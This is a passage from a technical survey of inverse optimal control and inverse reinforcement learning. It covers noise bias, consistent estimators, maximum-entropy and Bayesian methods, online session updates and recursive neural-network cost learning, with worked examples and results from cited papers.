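The incremental algorithm of Liang and colleagues fixes the weight of whichever feature is listed first. The choice of feature makes no difference with perfect data, but with noisy data, reordering the list can move the estimate from 0.91 to 1.20.

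Recording each run for longer makes the bias worse, because each later step adds almost nothing to the sum of $x^2$ but as much noise as the first. With $r = 1$, recordings of the first pair of steps give an estimate of 0.94, whereas recordings of the first ten pairs give 0.63. A parked cart gives $\hat q = 0$, as if the expert didn't care about position.

### Why late segments are fragile

Apart from the bias, late segments also make the estimate more sensitive to measurement error. A single pair of steps gives the estimate $d_k/x_k$, so an error of 0.001 in $d_k$ shifts it by $0.001/x_k$. At $x_1 = 0.382$ the shift is 0.003, but at $x_5 = 0.008$ it is 0.12. Averaging reduces this error, but slowly. Even with exact positions, the learner would need about 2,200 segments from the fifth step to match the precision of one from the first.

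When the data include both early and late segments, least squares gives the late ones little influence because it weights each estimate by $x_k^2$. If the data cover only the end of the motion, there are no early estimates to outweigh the noisy late ones.

Some weights are hard to recover from any part of a motion. *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control* (2025) tested a method that fits trajectories instead of minimising residuals, with 11 levels of noise added to joint movements. The error in the fitted trajectory grew in proportion to the noise, but at a few noise levels the recovered weights were far off. The paper attributes this to correlated features, such as joint velocity and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration). Changing their weights barely altered the optimal movement, and the wrong weights fitted the noisy movements slightly better than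 the true ones.

In continuous time, a longer window reduces the effect of noise, but *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) finds that it also increases discretisation and sampling error. In its simulations of connected masses, more demonstrations and cleaner measurements generally reduced the error in the estimated cost.

### The general result

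An estimator is consistent if it converges to the true value as the amount of data grows. In *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data* (2015, published in *Operations Research* in 2018), Aswani, Shen and Siddiq proved that neither the residual method of Keshavarz and colleagues nor a related method based on variational inequalities is consistent. As the data grows, even their predictions can fail to approach the best that the model allows.

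Aswani and colleagues explain that the methods minimise the wrong error, because they measure how far the recorded decisions are from optimal in terms of the objective and constraints, whereas noise shifts the decisions themselves. *Statistics with Set-Valued Functions* (2017) extends the result to experts who are only approximately optimal. A proof of inconsistency needs only one counterexample, so residual methods can still work in special cases, such as the cart with exact positions and $r$ fixed.

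The remedy is to compare the measured decisions with those that are optimal for the candidate weights. If the weights predict position $\hat x_k$, the expected squared mismatch is $(x_k - \hat x_k)^2 + \sigma^2$. Noise adds $\sigma^2$ for every choice of weights, so it doesn't move the minimum. Aswani and colleagues prove that this approach is consistent under mild conditions if different weights lead to different decisions.

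This is the statistical argument for the slower, nested methods. But Aswani and colleagues also prove that the problem is NP-hard in general, though the noise-free version can be solved in polynomial time. One of their two algorithms enumerates candidate parameter values, which is practical for at most four or five parameters. When the data cover only a segment of a trajectory, the learner must also know or estimate what comes after it.

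### Estimating the true inputs as well

Statisticians use the name "errors-in-variables" for regressions in which the explanatory variables are noisy. Rickenbach, Scampicchio and Zeilinger (2023), in *Inverse Optimal Control as an Errors-in-Variables Problem*, presented at the Learning for Dynamics and Control conference in 2024, treat the optimality conditions this way. They write the conditions as $J(U)\beta = 0$, where $U$ is the true input sequence and $\beta$ contains the weights and the multipliers for any limits. The learner has several noisy recordings $U_1, \dots, U_D$ of the same sequence and solves

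$$\min_{U,\,\beta}\ \sum_{d=1}^{D} (U - U_d)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (U - U_d) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(U)\beta = 0,$$

together with the conditions for the limits. The optimality conditions now hold exactly, but for the estimated inputs instead of the recorded ones. If the learner doesn't know the noise covariance $\Sigma$, it alternates between estimating $\Sigma$ and solving the problem. For Gaussian noise there is also a Bayesian version, which uses random sampling to estimate the covariance and find a good starting point.

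Both versions are consistent if the dynamics and limits are linear, the features are quadratic, the noise averages zero, and the solver finds the global minimum. With nonlinear dynamics, the solver may stop at a local minimum. The table gives the root-mean-square error in the weights, averaged over ten repetitions, with noise as a percentage of the mean input.

| Simulated system | Least squares, 5% noise | Errors-in-variables, 5% | Least squares, 20% noise | Errors-in-variables, 20% |
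|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring and damper | 2.38 | 0.57 | 2.89 | 1.05 |
| Bicycle | 3.20 | 0.29 | 3.18 | 0.98 |
| Blood glucose | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

The solver needed very careful tuning for the glucose model. For the bicycle, the least-squares error hardly changes with the noise level, so the bias described above is probably not its main cause. Mishandling of the input limit is more likely.

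The method requires repeated recordings of the same sequence, which are often unavailable. With 100 recordings of the same cart run, a learner could average the positions first. The noise variance would fall from 0.01 to 0.0001, and the bias would fall with it. If the learner instead squares the residuals of each recording and adds them up, the full 9% bias remains. Segments from different parts of different runs can't be averaged this way.

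### Noise hides the limits

When an expert pushes a motor to its limit, a noisy reading almost never equals that limit. A learner that allows a nonzero multiplier only when the reading equals the limit will therefore treat the expert as unconstrained. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger, 2025) replaces this yes-or-no decision with a smooth penalty, and the size of the noise determines how smooth it is. The method also averages the equations over all recordings before squaring them.

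With ten recordings and input noise of 5%, the standard method's error was 4.3 for a spring system, 8.6 for a pendulum and 373 for a bicycle, where the largest true weight was 10. The smooth penalty reduced these errors to 0.5, 0.9 and 0.25. At 0.01% noise, both methods were almost exact. A simpler fix, which treats any reading beyond the limit as contact, did slightly better on the spring but failed on the pendulum. This fix can't detect contact when noise moves the reading to the permitted side.

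### Correcting averages instead of trajectories

For the cart with $r$ fixed, if the noise variance is known, a learner can remove the bias by subtracting that variance from the measured average of $x^2$. This leaves $0.11 - 0.01 = 0.1$, and dividing by 0.1 gives $\hat q = 1$. *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (Wang, Ringh and Zhang, 2026) extends this idea to nonlinear systems.

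They begin with a different test of optimality. For candidate weights $\omega$ and a candidate value function $V$, define

$$\psi(x,u) = \omega^\top\phi(x,u) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(x') \mid x,u\big] - V(x),$$

where $x'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ the discount factor. If $V$ is the true cost-to-go, $\psi$ is the extra cost of choosing $u$ now instead of the best input. The expert is optimal for these weights exactly when some $V$ makes $\psi$ nonnegative everywhere and zero on average over the expert's own behaviour. For the cart, which has no discounting and pays for the position it reaches,

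$$\psi(x,u) = 2.618\,(u + 0.618\,x)^2,$$

which is zero for the expert's input and positive for any other. Unlike the derivative conditions, this test guarantees a global optimum.

The average of $\psi$ is weighted by the expert's occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which the expert visits each state-input pair. Since $\psi$ is linear in $\omega$ and $V$, the search for both is convex. Wang and colleagues approximate $V$ and $\psi$ with polynomials and enforce $\psi \ge 0$ with sums of squares. To exclude the all-zero solution, they require the integral of $\psi$ over all states and inputs to be at least 1.

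The data enter this problem only through averages of powers and products, called moments. Gaussian noise, for example, changes them in a known way:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde x^2] = \mathbb{E}[x^2] + \sigma^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\tilde x^4] = \mathbb{E}[x^4] + 6\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[x^2] + 3\sigma^4.$$

The learner can solve these equations from the lowest power upwards to get the noise-free moments. The dynamics provide further equations by linking the moments at one step to those at the next. A weighted least-squares fit combines both sets of equations.

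- The learner knows the distribution of the sensor noise, for instance from calibration, and the noise is independent of the states and inputs.
- It also knows the dynamics and the features, and states and inputs stay within bounded sets.
- The task is endless and discounted, and the expert follows one optimal policy throughout.
- The recordings are independent and long enough to include every state that the expert has a non-negligible chance of visiting later.

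The main theorem takes the number of recordings to infinity, then the degrees of the polynomials. In this limit the average of $\psi$ falls to zero, so the expert's behaviour becomes optimal for the estimated cost. The paper concludes that the estimate converges to the true cost, but this follows only if no other weights explain the behaviour. For example, an expert who always chooses zero input is optimal for both $u^2$ and $u^4$. The same researchers, Wang, Zhang and Ringh, stated this condition explicitly in their earlier paper, *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* (2025). The 2025 method allowed random disturbances to the system but assumed exact measurements. Its smoothness condition also excluded deterministic systems such as the cart, which the 2026 version allows.

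The first test of the 2026 method used a linear system with two states and one input, all between −1 and 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. It ran 100 trials with different random weights. With 256 recordings of ten steps, and the weight vector rescaled to length 1, the errors in the two state weights averaged less than 0.001, with standard deviations of 0.007 and 0.012.

The second test used a nonlinear heating system and recordings of only four steps. With 512 recordings, the average error was about 0.02 at all three noise levels, from 0.01 to 0.1. Beyond a certain point, more recordings made little difference because the polynomial approximation limited the accuracy. Higher-degree polynomials reduced the error when there was plenty of data.

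Higher-degree polynomials need many more coefficients in larger systems. The heating system has one state and one input, so a polynomial of degree 6 has 28 coefficients. The same degree would require 924 for the two-link arm and about 101,000 for the quadrotor.

### Learning in a single pass

Wang and colleagues process all recordings together, but their method doesn't require storing them. It uses only the means and covariances of the moments, so a learner could update these after each recording and solve the convex problem again whenever a new estimate is needed.

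For linear systems with quadratic features, a learner could also correct the segment method's running matrix $W$ by subtracting the known contribution of the noise. This would keep memory use fixed and leave the end of each segment free. But with only a few segments, the result can be close to zero or even negative, which makes the estimate erratic.

A proven single-pass method for nonlinear systems with noisy sensors seems to exist only in a weaker form. The filter of Zhao and Molloy has a guarantee of the form

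$$\mathbb{E}\,\|e_t\|^2 \le \eta\,\|e_0\|^2\,\vartheta^{\,t} + \nu, \qquad 0 < \vartheta < 1,$$

where $e_t$ is the error in the weights at step $t$. The effect of the first guess fades, but the constant $\nu$ need not, so the guarantee bounds the error without making it vanish. It also requires a first guess close enough to the truth and a known noise covariance. In simulations of five systems, including a cart with a pole and a rocket landing, the filter recovered the weights with negligible error. The noise was slight, with standard deviations between 0.0003 and 0.003.

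In repeated simulations of linear systems, Self and colleagues found that their observer handled noise better than earlier online methods when they set its correction gains as in a Kalman filter.

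## Maximum-entropy and Bayesian estimates updated session by session

The methods above measure how far the recorded behaviour departs from optimality. A probabilistic learner instead computes how likely the behaviour would be under each candidate objective. A detour makes an objective less probable without ruling it out. The learner can also combine evidence across sessions easily, by multiplying the probability of Monday's recordings under each objective by the probability of Tuesday's.

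### The least committed distribution

Suppose a driver has three routes to work, which take 10, 12 and 14 minutes, and the driver's trips average 11 minutes. The driver could get this average by taking the first two routes equally often, or by taking the first route on three trips out of four and the third route on the other. But each explanation assumes that the driver never takes one of the routes, and nothing in the data supports that assumption.

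Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settle the choice with the principle of maximum entropy. Among all distributions over trajectories that match the expert's feature expectations $\mu_E$, they take the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread. Write $\phi(\tau)$ for the feature totals of a trajectory $\tau$. The problem is

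$$\max_P\; -\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_\tau P(\tau)\,\phi(\tau) = \mu_E, \quad \sum_\tau P(\tau) = 1.$$

Attach a vector of multipliers $\omega$ to the first constraint and a number $\nu$ to the second. Setting the derivative with respect to each $P(\tau)$ to zero gives $-\log P(\tau) - 1 + \nu + \omega\cdot\phi(\tau) = 0$, and therefore

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{\,\omega\cdot\phi(\tau)}}{Z(\omega)}, \qquad Z(\omega) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{\,\omega\cdot\phi(\tau')}.$$

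The multipliers are the reward weights. Trajectories with equal reward are equally probable, and probability rises exponentially with reward. For the driver, the three routes have probabilities of 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6%, and the reward weight per minute is $-0.417$.

The learner finds the weights by maximising the average log-probability of the demonstrations,

$$L(\omega) = \omega\cdot\mu_E - \log Z(\omega), \qquad \nabla L(\omega) = \mu_E - \sum_\tau P(\tau)\,\phi(\tau).$$

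The gradient is the expert's feature totals minus those the current weights predict. With a weight of zero, the driver would use all routes equally and average 12 minutes. The gradient is then $11 - 12 = -1$, so the weight on a minute must decrease. The second derivative of $L$ is minus the variance of the features, so $L$ is concave and any local maximum is global. Dividing the gradient by the variance, which is 2.67 here, gives a Newton step to $-0.375$, close to the weight that maximizes $L$.

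When the gradient reaches zero, the features match, and by Abbeel and Ng's argument the learner performs as well as the expert whatever the expert's true weights are. It uses a single randomised policy instead of a mixture of several. The weights also now have a definite scale, because doubling them would describe a driver who chooses the fastest route more consistently. Their size therefore measures consistency as well as preference.

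### Why the normalising constant is expensive

The sum $Z(\omega)$ covers every trajectory the expert could have taken. With four actions and 50 steps there are about $10^{30}$ of them, and the sum changes whenever the weights do.

For a finite set of states, Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing trajectories. Their algorithm has two passes.

1. Starting from the end of the task, compute for each state the sum of $e^{\text{reward}}$ over all ways of continuing. Each state's sum follows from those of its successors.
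2. The share of this sum that begins with a given action is the probability of that action.
3. Starting from the initial state, use these probabilities to compute how often the expert would visit each state, and add up the features.

On a grid of 100 cells, the backward pass takes about 20,000 additions for the 50 steps. But this is itself a forward problem, and the learner has to solve it again after every change to the weights. Continuous states can't be listed one by one, so the learner has to estimate $Z$ from sampled trajectories.

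Ziebart and colleagues ran the largest test of 2008 using 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering a network of more than 300,000 road segments. They split the records into about 13,000 trips wherever a taxi stopped for long enough, and described each route by 22 features, such as miles of motorway and number of hard left turns. To save time, the learner compared each route only with other reasonably good ones. On 7,403 unseen trips, the most probable route between the start and destination shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 75.3% for maximum-margin planning and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route.

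The derivation is exact when actions have definite results. For random results, the 2008 method assumes that randomness has little effect on behaviour, which can lead to errors. For example, if an action brings a reward of 0 or 4 with equal chance, the backward pass averages $e^0$ and $e^4$, which gives the action the same value as a certain reward of 3.3. The model therefore gives this gamble a higher probability than a certain reward of 3, even though the gamble's average reward is 2.

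Maximum causal entropy corrects this by letting each choice depend only on what the expert knows at the time. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it the most popular formulation of the field. The policy is $\pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}$, with

$$V(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big].$$

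These are the usual equations for an optimal policy, with a smooth maximum in place of the ordinary one. The gamble is now worth its average, 2.

### Yesterday's posterior is today's prior

Maximum entropy gives one set of weights. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compute a probability for every reward function instead. They start from a prior $P(R)$, which can express, for example, that most states have almost no reward. Their expert is Boltzmann-rational:

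$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a;R)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a';R)}},$$

where $Q^*$ is the value of taking action $a$ and behaving optimally afterwards, and $\alpha$ expresses confidence in the expert. Whether people really choose in this way is a question for later.

Since the expert follows one fixed policy, the observed choices are independent once the reward is given. After two sessions with observations $O_1$ and $O_2$,

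$$P(R \mid O_1, O_2) \;\propto\; P(O_2 \mid R)\,P(R \mid O_1).$$

The posterior from the first session is the prior for the second. Suppose the learner thinks it equally likely that a minute costs the driver 0.2 or 0.6. On Monday the driver takes the 10-minute route, which raises the probability of 0.6 from 50% to 60%. On Tuesday the driver takes the 14-minute route, which lowers that probability to 32%. The opposite order would give the same final probability.

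Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning suits segments well because its evidence is a list of state-action pairs, and a segment is a short list of such pairs. The recovery matrix treats the effect of the unseen future as an unknown, whereas a Bayesian learner calculates that future for each candidate reward. The Bayesian method therefore needs less data, but it requires knowledge of what kind of task continues after the recording stops.

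Ramachandran and Amir treat the sum in the denominator as a constant in their posterior, although the sum depends on $R$. Taken literally, their formula with a uniform prior would be highest for the reward function that gives every state the maximum reward, regardless of what the expert did. Later versions, such as Suresh and Doshi's, keep the sum.

The posterior has no simple formula, so the learner draws samples from it. The sampler, PolicyWalk, takes small random steps through the space of rewards and accepts or rejects each step according to the new reward's probability. Each step requires the optimal values for the new reward, but PolicyWalk saves computation by keeping the current optimal policy and planning again only when the new reward makes a different policy better. The average of the samples is a good summary because the policy that is optimal for the average reward has the smallest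 expected loss. This holds because the value of any fixed policy is linear in the reward.

Planning still dominates the cost. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reverses the calculation by sampling the values $Q$ and computing the reward from them,

$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big],$$

which requires no planning. The simpler calculation also makes gradients available to guide the sampler. The method scaled better than PolicyWalk on problems with discrete states and also worked on continuous ones.

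The two likelihoods can assign different probabilities to equally good routes. If two of three equally good routes share their first road, maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one third. A Boltzmann-rational driver with the values $Q^*$ sees two equally good first roads and takes each half the time, so the separate route gets 50% and the others 25% each. These percentages can change on the return trip, where the same roads may divide at a different point. Ziebart and colleagues regard this as a defect. On the taxi data, the action-based model's most probable route shared 77.3% of its distance with the driver's, 1.5 percentage points less than the maximum-entropy model's. Computing the values with the smooth maximum removes the difference between the likelihoods, because a road with two good continuations then gets a higher value.

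### Sessions and a running average

*A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* divides learning over a long period into sessions, a structure that neither derivation specifies. Each session takes the expert's decision problem without its reward, the demonstrations that have arrived since the last session, and the previous estimate. It returns a revised estimate. A session can be as small as one state-action pair or as large as a day's recordings.

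Sessions can continue indefinitely or stop by one of two rules. The first rule stops them when the log-likelihood of all the demonstrations so far changes by no more than a chosen amount from one session to the next. This shows that the estimate has settled, but not that it is right. For example, a learner that sees the same corridor every day will soon stop, whatever happens in the other corridors. The second rule stops them when a new session no longer reduces the value lost by following the learned policy instead of the expert's. It requires the expert's true policy, so it is useful only for testing.

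In maximum-entropy learning, the demonstrations affect the weights only through their average features. The learner can therefore update the average and delete the recordings:

$$\hat\mu_{1:i} = \frac{n_{1:i-1}\,\hat\mu_{1:i-1} + n_i\,\hat\mu_i}{n_{1:i-1} + n_i},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of trajectories in session $i$. After 20 trips averaging 11 minutes and five more averaging 12, the driver's average is 11.2 and the weight on a minute moves from $-0.417$ to $-0.320$. Like the matrix $W$ in the segment method, this memory never grows. The learner starts each search from the previous weights, which are usually close to the new ones. If trips have different destinations, each destination has its own $Z$, so the learner also has to remember how many trips went where.

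### Filling in what the learner didn't see

The average features of a partly hidden trajectory are unknown. Suppose the learner watches ten trips. The driver takes the 10-minute route on six of them. On the other four, the driver turns off and disappears from view, so the learner can't tell whether the trip took 12 or 14 minutes. If the learner ignored these four trips, only 10-minute ones would remain, and the estimated cost of a minute would grow without limit.

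Expectation-maximisation alternates between guessing the hidden parts and fitting the weights.

- E-step: with the current weights, compute the probability of each way of completing the trajectory, and average the features over all of them.
- M-step: treat the result as the expert's feature expectations and find the maximum-entropy weights.

With a starting weight of zero, the two hidden routes are equally likely and average 13 minutes. The average over all ten trips is then 11.2 minutes, and the M-step gives a weight of $-0.32$. This weight makes the 12-minute route more likely than the other hidden route, so the next average is 11.08 minutes and the next weight is $-0.38$. The weight settles at $-0.39$ after further rounds. The model then gives the 10-minute route a probability of 60%, which is its share of the observed trips.

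This example has a single solution, but hidden data generally make the problem nonconvex, so the procedure can stop at a local optimum. Researchers therefore repeat it from random starting weights and keep the solution with the highest entropy.

When parts of the recordings are hidden, the running average becomes an approximation. A learner that keeps every recording can fill the gaps in earlier sessions again using better weights from later ones, but a learner that keeps only the average cannot revise its earlier guesses. Calculating the exact likelihood for the first stopping rule would also require the old recordings. The 2018 guarantee that the likelihood rises from session to session applies only once the earlier data greatly outnumber the new.

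Instead of alternating, Suresh and Doshi add up the probabilities of all possible completions, multiply by a prior on the weights and maximise the result by gradient ascent. For the driver, this means searching directly for the weight that gives the 10-minute route a probability of 60%. They compared their method with expectation-maximisation on the onion-sorting task, using 12 demonstrations in which an average of four states were hidden and about 30% of observations were wrong. Their method was more than ten times as fast. A robot then sorted 50 artificial onions with each learned policy. With their method, 92% of the onions it put in the bin were blemished, and it found 77% of the blemished onions. With expectation-maximisation, these figures were 62% and 64%. On a much smaller grid problem, expectation-maximisation was marginally faster but less accurate.

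A camera may also record things unrelated to the expert. Bogert and Doshi (2021), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments*, treat the source of each observation as unknown, either the expert or one of a known list of distractions, and estimate the sources along with the hidden states. In a simulated grid with up to 13 distractions, the learner performed nearly as well as one given the true trajectories, provided it had plausible initial guesses about the sources. The model can also use reflections in a shiny surface to locate an expert who is out of direct view.

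### The patrol experiment

The 2018 paper tested the session method in simulation. Two guards patrol a hallway and can see three cells ahead. The learner watches from a fixed position that shows only part of their route, infers the guards' preferences, predicts their movements and tries to reach a goal unseen. The guards' reward has six features, but only two have nonzero weights. The batch method processed all the trajectories together, while the incremental one processed one trajectory per session.

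The incremental learner did slightly worse than the batch learner at first, but about equally well once both had enough data. As the data grew, it became about four times as fast as the batch learner. With the whole hallway visible, the incremental learner reached the goal undetected in about 65% of runs. The batch learner did not exceed 40% at any level of visibility.

The paper attributes much of this gap to timeouts, runs where the learner ran out of time before producing an estimate. When little of the hallway was visible, the batch learner timed out in more than half of the runs, while the incremental one rarely did. But with the whole hallway visible, the batch learner timed out in only 10% of runs. Succeeding in all of those would have raised its success rate to at most 50%, so something else must account for the remaining 15 points. The paper acknowledges other factors but doesn't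 identify them.

Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2021), in *I2RL*, later reported better results than the batch method and an online imitation method in tests with simulated and physical robots in patrol areas of several sizes. In *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Learned Observation Model* (Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, 2022), they extended the sessions to noisy observations and had the learner estimate its sensors' errors.

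### What the error bound requires

*A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also proves a bound. With $K$ features between 0 and 1 and $n$ fully observed trajectories, the learned weights fall short of the expert's true weights by at most $\varepsilon$ in log-likelihood, with probability at least $1-\delta$, where

$$\delta = 2K\exp\!\left(-\frac{n\,\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}{2K^2}\right).$$

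Solving for the number of trajectories gives

$$n = \frac{2K^2}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\log\frac{2K}{\delta}.$$

For the six features of the patrol, a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 0.5 and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 158,000 trajectories. At one a minute, the learner would have to watch continuously for 110 days. With fewer than about 72,000 trajectories, $\delta$ is greater than 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 would multiply the requirement by 100.

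The bound therefore doesn't explain why the learner got past the guards. It allows for the worst case, in which each of the six feature totals can vary over its full range of 0 to 10 and their errors add up. The totals vary far less when guards repeat the same circuit. The bound also limits only the loss of likelihood, not the error in the weights. When parts of a trajectory are hidden, sampling the possible completions adds further error.

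### Forecasting from a body camera

*First-Person Activity Forecasting with Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rhinehart and Kitani, 2016) uses shorter sessions and an update that takes less computation. A person wears a camera on a hat, and the system, called DARKO, predicts where they are going. It starts without a list of states or goals and builds both from the video. Its states combine the person's position, the objects they are holding and the kind of room where they last stopped. When the person stops, DARKO records a goal and ends the session.

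At the end of each session, DARKO takes one gradient step using only the latest trajectory, then shrinks the weights if they exceed a fixed length. It doesn't keep an average of past features. A regret guarantee covers this procedure. To predict a goal $g$ from an unfinished trajectory, DARKO uses

$$P(g \mid s_0,\dots,s_t) \;\propto\; P(g)\,e^{V_g(s_t) - V_g(s_0)},$$

where $V_g(s)$ is the value of being at $s$ on the way to $g$. A goal becomes more probable as the person makes progress towards it. If someone picks up a mug in the study and walks towards the kitchen, the kitchen gains probability with every step.

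The recordings came from two homes, two offices and a laboratory, and contained about 200 trajectories. The table gives the average probability that each method assigned to the true goal. The middle columns use automatically detected stops and objects, and the last column uses human labels.

| Place | DARKO | Best alternative | Equal probabilities | DARKO with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
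| Home 1 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| Home 2 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Office 1 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| Office 2 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| Laboratory | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.88 |

Correct labels raised the average by 0.27, far more than DARKO's lead over the best alternative. The main obstacle in 2016 was therefore computer vision, which has improved greatly since. Even with better vision, DARKO can't predict a goal until the person has been there once. The participants also followed scripts they had helped write, so their days were probably more regular than real ones.

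### Neural networks and the log of a sum

All these methods need a list of features. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the list with a small neural network, with parameters $\theta$, that outputs a cost $c_\theta$. The aim is to update $\theta$ after every observation, as a Kalman filter does with its estimate, without storing past observations. Intended uses include working out an adversary's goals while there is still time to respond.

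The starting point is the maximum-entropy loss, with $Z$ estimated from trajectories $\tau'_j$ that the learner's own controller generates with probability density $q$:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N c_\theta(\tau_i) \;+\; \log\left(\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M \frac{e^{-c_\theta(\tau'_j)}}{q(\tau'_j)}\right).$$

A recursive method needs a loss that grows by one separate term per observation, so that it can summarise the old terms and discard them. The first part of the loss has this form, but the second part, which contains the logarithm of a sum over sampled trajectories, does not. Each sampled trajectory affects the gradient in proportion to its share of that sum. For example, adding a second sample of equal weight reduces the first sample's share from 100% to 50%. Every new sample therefore changes the effect of all the old ones, and every change in $\theta$ also changes the shares.

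The solution is to move the logarithm inside the sum. Write $y_j$ for the fractions in the sum. For any average, $\log(\text{average of } y_j)$ is at least as large as the average of $\log y_j$. If all the $y_j$ lie between two positive numbers $a$ and $b$, there is also a limit on how much larger it can be:

$$\log\Big(\frac1M\sum_j y_j\Big) \;\le\; \frac1M\sum_j \log y_j + \log\frac{(a+b)^2}{4ab}.$$

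The paper keeps $y_j$ within limits by restricting the network's output and the controller's range. The last term is then a constant, and $q$ is fixed during each update. With one sampled trajectory per observation, this leaves

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \big[c_\theta(\tau_i) - c_\theta(\tau'_i)\big].$$

This is a moment-matching loss. It lowers the cost of what the expert did and raises the cost of what the learner's controller did, one pair at a time.

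The bound can be very loose. If the logarithms of $y_j$ span a range of 1, the two sides differ by at most 0.24, but with a range of 100 they can differ by 98.6. Adding a constant to a loss doesn't move its minimum, but the minimum of a loose upper bound can be far from that of the original loss. In the driver example, with a cost of $w$ per minute and controller samples that average 12 minutes, the new loss is $11w - 12w = -w$, which keeps falling as $w$ grows, while the original loss has its minimum at $w = 0.417$. The recursive method can still work because it takes only a small step and then draws new samples from a controller that uses the new cost. Once those samples also average 11 minutes, the gradient is zero.

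Each step is a Newton update. Let $g_i$ and $g'_i$ be the gradients of the cost for the expert's observation and the sampled one, and $C_i$ and $C'_i$ the matrices of second derivatives. Then

$$P_i = \Big[(P_{i-1} + Q)^{-1} + C_i - C'_i\Big]^{-1}, \qquad \theta_i = \theta_{i-1} - P_i\,(g_i - g'_i).$$

The learner stores only $\theta$ and the matrix $P$, which plays the same role as the covariance in a Kalman filter. $P$ accumulates information about curvature and sets the size of each step, so nobody has to choose a learning rate. The small matrix $Q$ keeps $P$ from shrinking to zero, at which point new data would no longer change $\theta$.

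A Kalman filter minimises squared errors, which always curve upwards. Here $C_i - C'_i$ is a difference and can have either sign, so the formula alone doesn't ensure that a step reduces the loss. For a cost that is linear in its weights, both matrices are zero and $P$ grows by $Q$ at every step.

### How well it works

The tests used standard simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a weak car out of a valley, and making a two-legged "cheetah" and a one-legged hopper run. An expert trained on the true reward supplied one trajectory per task, and the learner saw only the states in that trajectory. Five earlier methods received the same trajectory and used the same type of controller. The numbers are average rewards over all rounds of learning, from 12 repetitions, scaled so that the expert's reward is 1.

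| | Pole | Car | Cheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive method | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Best earlier method, whole trajectory at once | 0.95 | 0.25 | −0.23 | 0.80 |
| Best earlier method, one observation at a time | 0.84 | not reported | 0.14 | not reported |

Simply feeding the earlier methods one observation at a time made them worse on the pole and better on the cheetah, but not as good as the recursive method. The recursive method's advantage is large on the car and the cheetah. The averages include the early rounds, so they reflect how fast a method learns as well as how good its final result is.

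In a fourth kind of test, a moving target inferred the objective of a radar that was chasing it. A radar controlled by the learned objective averaged a true reward of 925, compared with 423 for the best of three earlier methods. All these scores measure behaviour, not how well the network recovered the expert's cost.

"Online" here refers more to the order of the updates than to the test conditions. The learner went through the same expert trajectory many times on every task except the pole task, where one pass was enough. Its controller also needs a model of the system, and it simulated 2,000 possible 50-step futures at each step of the pole task. One pass through the 150 steps took about 30 seconds on an Nvidia H200 processor.

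Memory use is fixed for a given network but grows with the square of its number of parameters. The radar network has 641 parameters, so $P$ has about 411,000 entries. A network with a million parameters would need a trillion entries. The paper suggests standard approximations to $P$ for larger networks but leaves them for future work.

In *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) address the stability of each update instead. They alternate between improving the policy once and changing the reward once, which avoids solving a full forward problem each time. They limit each reward change so that the likelihood of the expert's behaviour can't fall. This guarantee depends on computing the best policy for each reward exactly, which their practical algorithm only approximates. The algorithm also learns from a fixed set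 of demonstrations, so the guarantee doesn't extend to a learner that discards each observation after using it.

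## Error bounds when choices or corrections arrive one at a time

A navigation app recommends a route every morning, and the driver is worse off for each bad recommendation it makes while it is still learning. The total loss from these mistakes can matter as much as the accuracy of the final estimate. Research on online inverse linear optimisation seeks bounds on that total when the objective is a weighted sum of features. Each round has three steps.

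1. A set $X_t$ of options becomes available. Each option $x$ is a list of $d$ feature values, and its reward is $\omega^*\cdot x$, where $\omega^*$ holds the expert's unknown weights.
2. The learner recommends $\hat x_t$, the best option under its current guess $\hat\omega_t$.
3. The expert picks $x_t$, the best option under $\omega^*$. The learner sees the choice but no rewards.

An option can be a complete trajectory, with its feature totals as $x$, or a segment. An optimal expert moving between two known states takes the best of all paths of the same duration that join them, so those paths are the options for a segment, and the unseen future does not affect the choice.

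The regret is the reward lost by following the recommendations, measured with the expert's weights:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\omega^*\cdot(x_t-\hat x_t).$$

The learner can't compute this, because it doesn't know $\omega^*$. It can compute the suboptimality loss,

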